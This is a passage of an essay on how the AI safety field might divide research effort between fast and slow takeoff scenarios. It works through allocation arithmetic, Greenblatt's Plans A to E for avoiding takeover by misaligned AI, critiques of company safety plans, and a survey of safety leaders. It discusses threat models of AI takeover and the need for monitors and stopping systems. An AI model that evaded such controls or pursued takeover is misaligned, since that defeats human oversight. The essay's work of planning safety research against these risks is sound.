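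The field can calculate its allocation more quickly by dividing the total work anyone will do between the worlds in proportion to their weights, then subtracting what others are already doing in each. Here the total is 6,100 researcher-years. The fast world's share is one ninth, or about 678, and others supply 100 of that, which leaves 578 for the field. If others already do more than a world's share, the field should put nothing there.

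The best split depends heavily on how much others will do in the slow world:

| Others' work in the slow world (researcher-years) | Field's work for the fast world | Field's work for the slow world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 133 | 867 |
| 5,000 | 578 | 422 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Equally likely to be 1,000 or 10,000 | 272 | 728 |

In the last row, others do an average of 5,500 researcher-years of work. This average again exaggerates how crowded the slow world is, so a planner who used it would put 633 researcher-years into the fast world, more than twice the right amount.

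The exact split matters less. This table returns to the case where others supply 5,000 and shows how much of the best possible gain the field would get from other ways of dividing its effort:

| How the field divides its 1,000 researcher-years | Share of the best possible gain |
| --- | --- |
| 578 fast, 422 slow | 100% |
| Evenly | 99.7% |
| All fast | 94% |
| By the weights alone (111 fast, 889 slow) | 80% |
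| All slow | 57% |

The field would lose almost nothing by splitting its effort evenly across takeoff speeds. Dividing effort in proportion to the weights does much worse, even though it sounds more careful, because it ignores what everyone else is doing.

Dividing a real budget between whole worlds is also too coarse, because companies will neglect some slow-takeoff problems far more than others. If a fast takeoff is 30% likely and others would put 1,000 researcher-years into preparing for it, but only 800 into a neglected and equally tractable slow-takeoff problem, then under the shortcut the field would put all 1,000 of its own researcher-years into the slow-takeoff problem. If others were going to put 100,000 researcher-years into that problem, the field would put nothing into it.

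### One person's choice

At the best split between fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff work, an extra researcher-year is worth the same spent on either. One person who spends five years on fast takeoff instead of slow takeoff lowers the value of further fast-takeoff work by less than 1%. So if the field is already close to the best split, people should work where they are most productive, and even a small advantage in skill or motivation is enough reason to choose one over the other.

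If the field is far from the right split, a small productivity advantage doesn't justify working on the side that already has too many researchers. Suppose all 1,000 researcher-years were going to the slow world. An extra researcher-year would then be worth 7.5 times as much in the fast world, so a researcher would have to be more than 7.5 times as productive on slow-takeoff problems to justify staying with them. Few people who could do both kinds of work are likely to have an advantage that large, but someone trained only in labor law or international relations might.

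Specializing makes sense for a person because expertise takes years to build, but if everyone does the same calculation, they may all specialize in the same thing. If others supply only 1,000 researcher-years in the slow world, the first researcher-year is still worth 25% more in the fast one. But if the whole field focuses on the fast world for that reason, it gets only 41% of the possible gain. Researchers therefore need to know what others plan to do, as well as what they are doing now.

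Individual choices could also distort the split because people hate looking silly, and someone who prepares for an unlikely event will usually appear to have wasted their time. Cotton-Barratt made this point about AI that arrives soon, but it applies to any unlikely scenario. If a fast takeoff is 30% likely, there is a 70% chance that everyone who specializes in it will spend years preparing for something that doesn't happen. Funders can partly correct for this by judging the work on what people knew when they chose it.

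He also concluded that an unusually good opportunity in one scenario is often better than a typical one in the other. So a funder with a rough target for each takeoff speed shouldn't reject an excellent project just to hit the target exactly. Forethought gives funders and direct workers different advice because money and people differ in how quickly they can be put to use.

### Work that helps at every speed

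Projects that help in both fast- and slow-takeoff worlds reduce the need to choose between them, and they are most attractive once the field has filled the worst gaps. In the first example, if the field has reached the best split, a general project beats a specialized one if it is more than half as effective in each world. If the field hasn't spent any effort yet, the general project has to be at least 86% as effective as work designed for the fast world, because nearly all of the value of extra work is in that world.

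The monitors, stopping systems, security and outside evaluators discussed earlier are plausible examples. Another is reducing the alignment tax, the extra time and resources needed to build an AI system safely. Suppose a careful company is one month ahead of its rivals and needs four months for its next training run. A safety method that makes the run 50% longer would add two months and put the company behind. If the method made the run only 10% longer, the delay would be about 12 days, and the company would keep more than half its lead.

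In a slow takeoff, the same saving helps in a different way, because many companies have to adopt the method, including some that care little about safety. Those companies might accept 1% more training time, but would very probably reject a hundredfold increase in computing costs and three more years of testing.

But a method can require little effort and still not work at every takeoff speed. Two weeks of human checking for each new model is a small burden if models come out twice a year, but impossible if they come out every week. Before counting a project as useful in both worlds, a funder should ask what the project would do in the first month of a fast takeoff and in the fifth year of a slow one.

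The field still needs specialists even if it does good general-purpose work. Cotton-Barratt recommended considering separate efforts for different scenarios instead of looking for a single strategy for all of them. A single strategy might leave out what makes each scenario difficult, such as the lack of time in a fast takeoff and the number of competing companies in a slow one.

### What to start now and what can wait

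The budget example treats a researcher-year as equally useful whenever it happens, but some work takes so long to pay off that postponing it means not doing it at all. Forethought gives the example of supporting candidates for junior political offices, since they need years to reach more influential ones. Outreach to high school students and building up AI safety research in China also take a long time. These examples are about preparing for a later AGI, but a ten-year takeoff would also leave time for some of this work.

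Fast-takeoff work has to come early because there may be no time for it later. It is also easier to redirect, since researchers who prepare for a fast takeoff and get a slow one can spend the following years on something else, while those who make the opposite mistake may have only weeks to change direction. This favors doing urgent fast-takeoff work and slow-starting work now, and leaving most short slow-takeoff projects until people know more.

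Waiting can be valuable if good evidence is coming. In the first example, suppose evidence next year will move the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to either 5% or 35%, with equal probability. At 5%, the field should put only about 56 researcher-years into the fast world. At 35%, it should put in all 1,000. Deciding after seeing the evidence makes the field's work worth 16% more than committing now. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as it used up less than about 24% of the researcher-years.

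That is the most favorable case for waiting. Waiting helps only if the evidence arrives before takeoff, and the delay would do the most damage in a fast takeoff. Moving researchers between subjects is also harder than changing numbers in a formula. A funder can keep some flexibility without leaving people idle, for instance by giving shorter grants for work that depends heavily on takeoff speed and paying researchers to learn a second area.

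It also helps to decide in advance which evidence would change the split. The table gives some examples, based on rough judgment:

| New evidence | Where more effort should go |
| --- | --- |
| AI companies publish data showing that *r*, the strength of the software feedback loop, is well above 1 | Fast takeoffs |
| Rival companies accept waiting periods that someone can enforce | Finding and fixing failures between models |
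| Companies start hiring safety staff much faster | Fast takeoffs, and slow-takeoff problems that companies still ignore |
| A new learning method begins to overtake large language models | Safety of the new method, and fast takeoffs |

The third row is unrelated to how quickly AI improves, so a funder who watched only for signs of takeoff speed would miss it.

### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Greenblatt divides the problem in a more practical way, by how much political will there is to reduce the risk of AI takeover. More political will usually means more lead time for safety work. His 2025 framework has four plans and a fifth case in which almost nobody is trying:

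| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years, with a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months of lead time, then a quick and perhaps "janky" handover of the work to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support from above | A limited amount of computing power |
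| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to increase political will |

The 7% and 75% risks of takeover mentioned earlier are Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A and E. He thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which makes AI companies' staff and leaders especially important. His recommendation depends on both how likely and how dangerous each plan is. Plan A is much safer, but preparing for it does little good if countries never cooperate.

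We can check this with estimates from *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt helped write. Its plans have the same letters but aren't identical to the earlier ones. Hamamoto reports how likely five of its authors think each plan is. The last column below uses the midpoint of each range and the earlier measure of how much added work helps, *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover. It leaves out differences in how many people will work on each plan.

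| *AI 2040* plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding takeover | Share of the value of added work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: verified international slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 9% |
| B: sabotage of China's projects | 8–15% | 50% | 15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 21% |
| C: leading company gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% | 19% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 36% |

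Plans C, C+ and D together account for about three-quarters of the value, which supports Greenblatt's recommendation. Plan D ranks first even though it is the most likely to fail, because it is much more likely to happen than any other plan. Accounting for crowding would probably favor it further, since few people would be working on safety in a race.

The calculation covers only work that helps within a plan. It leaves out the value of moving the world from one plan to another, which could be larger. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk of takeover by 0.68 percentage points.

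The distinction between Plans C and D also looks shaky. Plan C requires a company to be months ahead and willing to use that lead for safety. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of the race to have only a small lead and doesn't expect it to slow down alone. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic wants to race to the most capable AI it can control and then pause for alignment research, but will probably be less than a month ahead.

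If so, Plan C would give safety researchers less than half the minimum time Greenblatt assumed and would start to look like Plan D. Research that needs six months of a company's full attention would be a poor bet. A small team with limited computing power needs methods it can use immediately, and outside researchers can develop and test some of those beforehand. Regulation that also slows the leader's rivals could restore some of the lost time.

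### Plans that don't depend on one chain of assumptions

Greenblatt's framework spreads effort across several possible situations, but many safety plans describe only one. Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls these plans depth-first. They set out a series of steps and fail if any step fails.

The main example is the safety plan Google published in April 2025, which Dickens considers the best from any leading AI company. Dickens lists eight conditions it depends on:

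- AI improves fairly predictably, without very large jumps.
- When new abilities appear, there is enough time to work out how to handle them.
- Someone can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
- Tests can bring out dangerous abilities if a model has them.
- The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or people can easily notice or manage its misalignment.
- Google spends enough of its computing power on safety instead of something more profitable.
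- AI good enough to solve alignment isn't already an existential threat.
- AI below the level of superintelligence can solve alignment.

Even if each of the eight conditions has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 43%, assuming they are independent. The first two concern takeoff directly. The first rules out a sudden jump but not a smooth, fast takeoff. The second rules out any takeoff too fast for people to respond to, whether or not it involves a jump.

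A breadth-first plan combines several actions that depend on different things, so one can work if another fails. Google's plan already does some of this by including measures both to stop models from having harmful goals and to limit the damage if they do. The fifth condition is broad in the same way, because any one of several things can satisfy it. Dickens wants this breadth throughout a plan but thinks it matters most at the top level.

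A numerical example shows why the top level matters. Suppose a fast takeoff is 30% likely and a company has three safety methods, each with a 60% chance of working in a slow takeoff but only a 10% chance in a fast one. If their failures are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is 74%. If the company replaces one of them with a method that has a 40% chance of working at either speed, that chance rises to 79%, even though the new method is slightly less likely to work on average. In a fast takeoff, the chance that at least one works nearly doubles, from 27% to 51%.

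Dickens would like governments to require AI companies to plan for a list of possible futures, including different takeoff speeds. A company would then have to say what it would do if it had two weeks to respond instead of two years. The plan might not be good, but outsiders could see whether the company had one. Dickens wrote most of the essay soon after Google's plan came out, and wasn't sure whether companies had improved their plans since.

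According to Dickens, the broadest published plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and how each could turn out well. They favor building the ability to halt AI development and then using it. Dickens reads their report as showing that this strategy depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. But Dickens acknowledges that the number of conditions matters less than the probability that they all hold, since one very unlikely condition can be worse than five easy ones.

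Breadth can also make a plan too vague to check. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) complains that most proposals for handling an intelligence explosion stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures. That makes them harder to assess, and a plan that nobody has worked through even once is more likely to contain hidden problems or contradictions. He would prefer many competing scenarios, each worked out in detail.

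A planner can reconcile these two ideas by writing several specific plans instead of one general one. A plan for a six-month takeoff might specify who can stop a training run and which safety problems AI researchers will work on first. A ten-year plan would need to cover how the company would respond if its rivals refused to slow down. Writing both plans takes more effort, but it shows which preparations they share and which a funder would have to pay for separately.

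### What safety leaders want more of

In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, answered a survey. It asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Fifty-nine respondents allowed the organizers to publish their answers.

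| Problem | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| People using AI to take over, for example by creating a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Making the future better, beyond avoiding catastrophe | +0.51 |
| Takeover by misaligned AI | −0.14 |

The average for misaligned AI combines opposing views. Respondents who gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 leaned toward putting more resources into misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned clearly toward fewer. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone.

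Respondents could also choose up to three sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety, which came tenth out of 14. If everyone had picked three at random, each sub-field would have got about 21%. The most popular choices were advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy.

That looks different from Greenblatt's advice to focus on Plans C and D, because advocacy and policy are mostly ways to create the political will for Plans A and B, although corporate advocacy could help with C. The two views are compatible if the leaders think technical work already has enough people compared with policy. They were asked about *additional* resources, so a low ranking doesn't mean they thought the work was unimportant.

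One critic of the survey wrote that the organizers had invited people partly because they already shared certain views, and had then given them widely read memos arguing for more work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organizer replied that for most of the time attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. Another critic listed five schools of thought, including MIRI's and the movement to pause AI, that differ from the group's usual outlook. An attendee thought that two or three of the five were reasonably well represented.

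People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to work on AI safety. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of estimates for the year full automation becomes 50% likely ran from about 2045 to some time after 2120, according to one commenter's reading. The median in the leaders' survey was 2033. The surveys used different definitions, and much has happened since 2023, but the gap is large enough to suggest that selection explains part of it.

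The wording was also ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and voted for more of almost everything, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another. The average of −0.14 is so close to zero that this ambiguity could easily have changed its sign.

The survey had no question about takeoff speed, so its results can't show whether different views about takeoff explain part of the disagreement over misaligned AI. People who expect AGI soon may also expect a faster takeoff, but they might simply think there is less time to solve the problem, or that fewer other people will work on it.

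In 2023, Justen, Base and Li invited 54 AI safety experts to say whether the field should spend its resources quickly or pace itself, and summarized 19 replies. Takeoff came up only in the reasons people gave. About eight favored pacing, citing reasons that included slow takeoff, the youth of the field and likely further chances to influence policy. Those who wanted to move faster mentioned short timelines and said more resources would likely arrive later. The sample is tiny, and the respondents answered quickly.

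### Comparing funders' priorities

Funders' stated priorities suggest which takeoffs they are preparing for. Tallinn's include both attempts to slow AI and safeguards that could help at any takeoff speed. Kidd funded basic alignment research partly as insurance against an intelligence explosion. We can't tell from Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 how it divides its money between fast and slow takeoffs.

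A funder could show how its spending is split between takeoff speeds by estimating how useful each grant would be at each speed. Suppose it spends $10 million on work that helps only in a fast takeoff, $60 million on work that helps only in a slow one, and $30 million on work that is fully useful in both. Then $40 million of its spending would be useful in a fast takeoff and $90 million in a slow one. If several funders published such estimates, each could see what the others were leaving out before deciding what to fund next.
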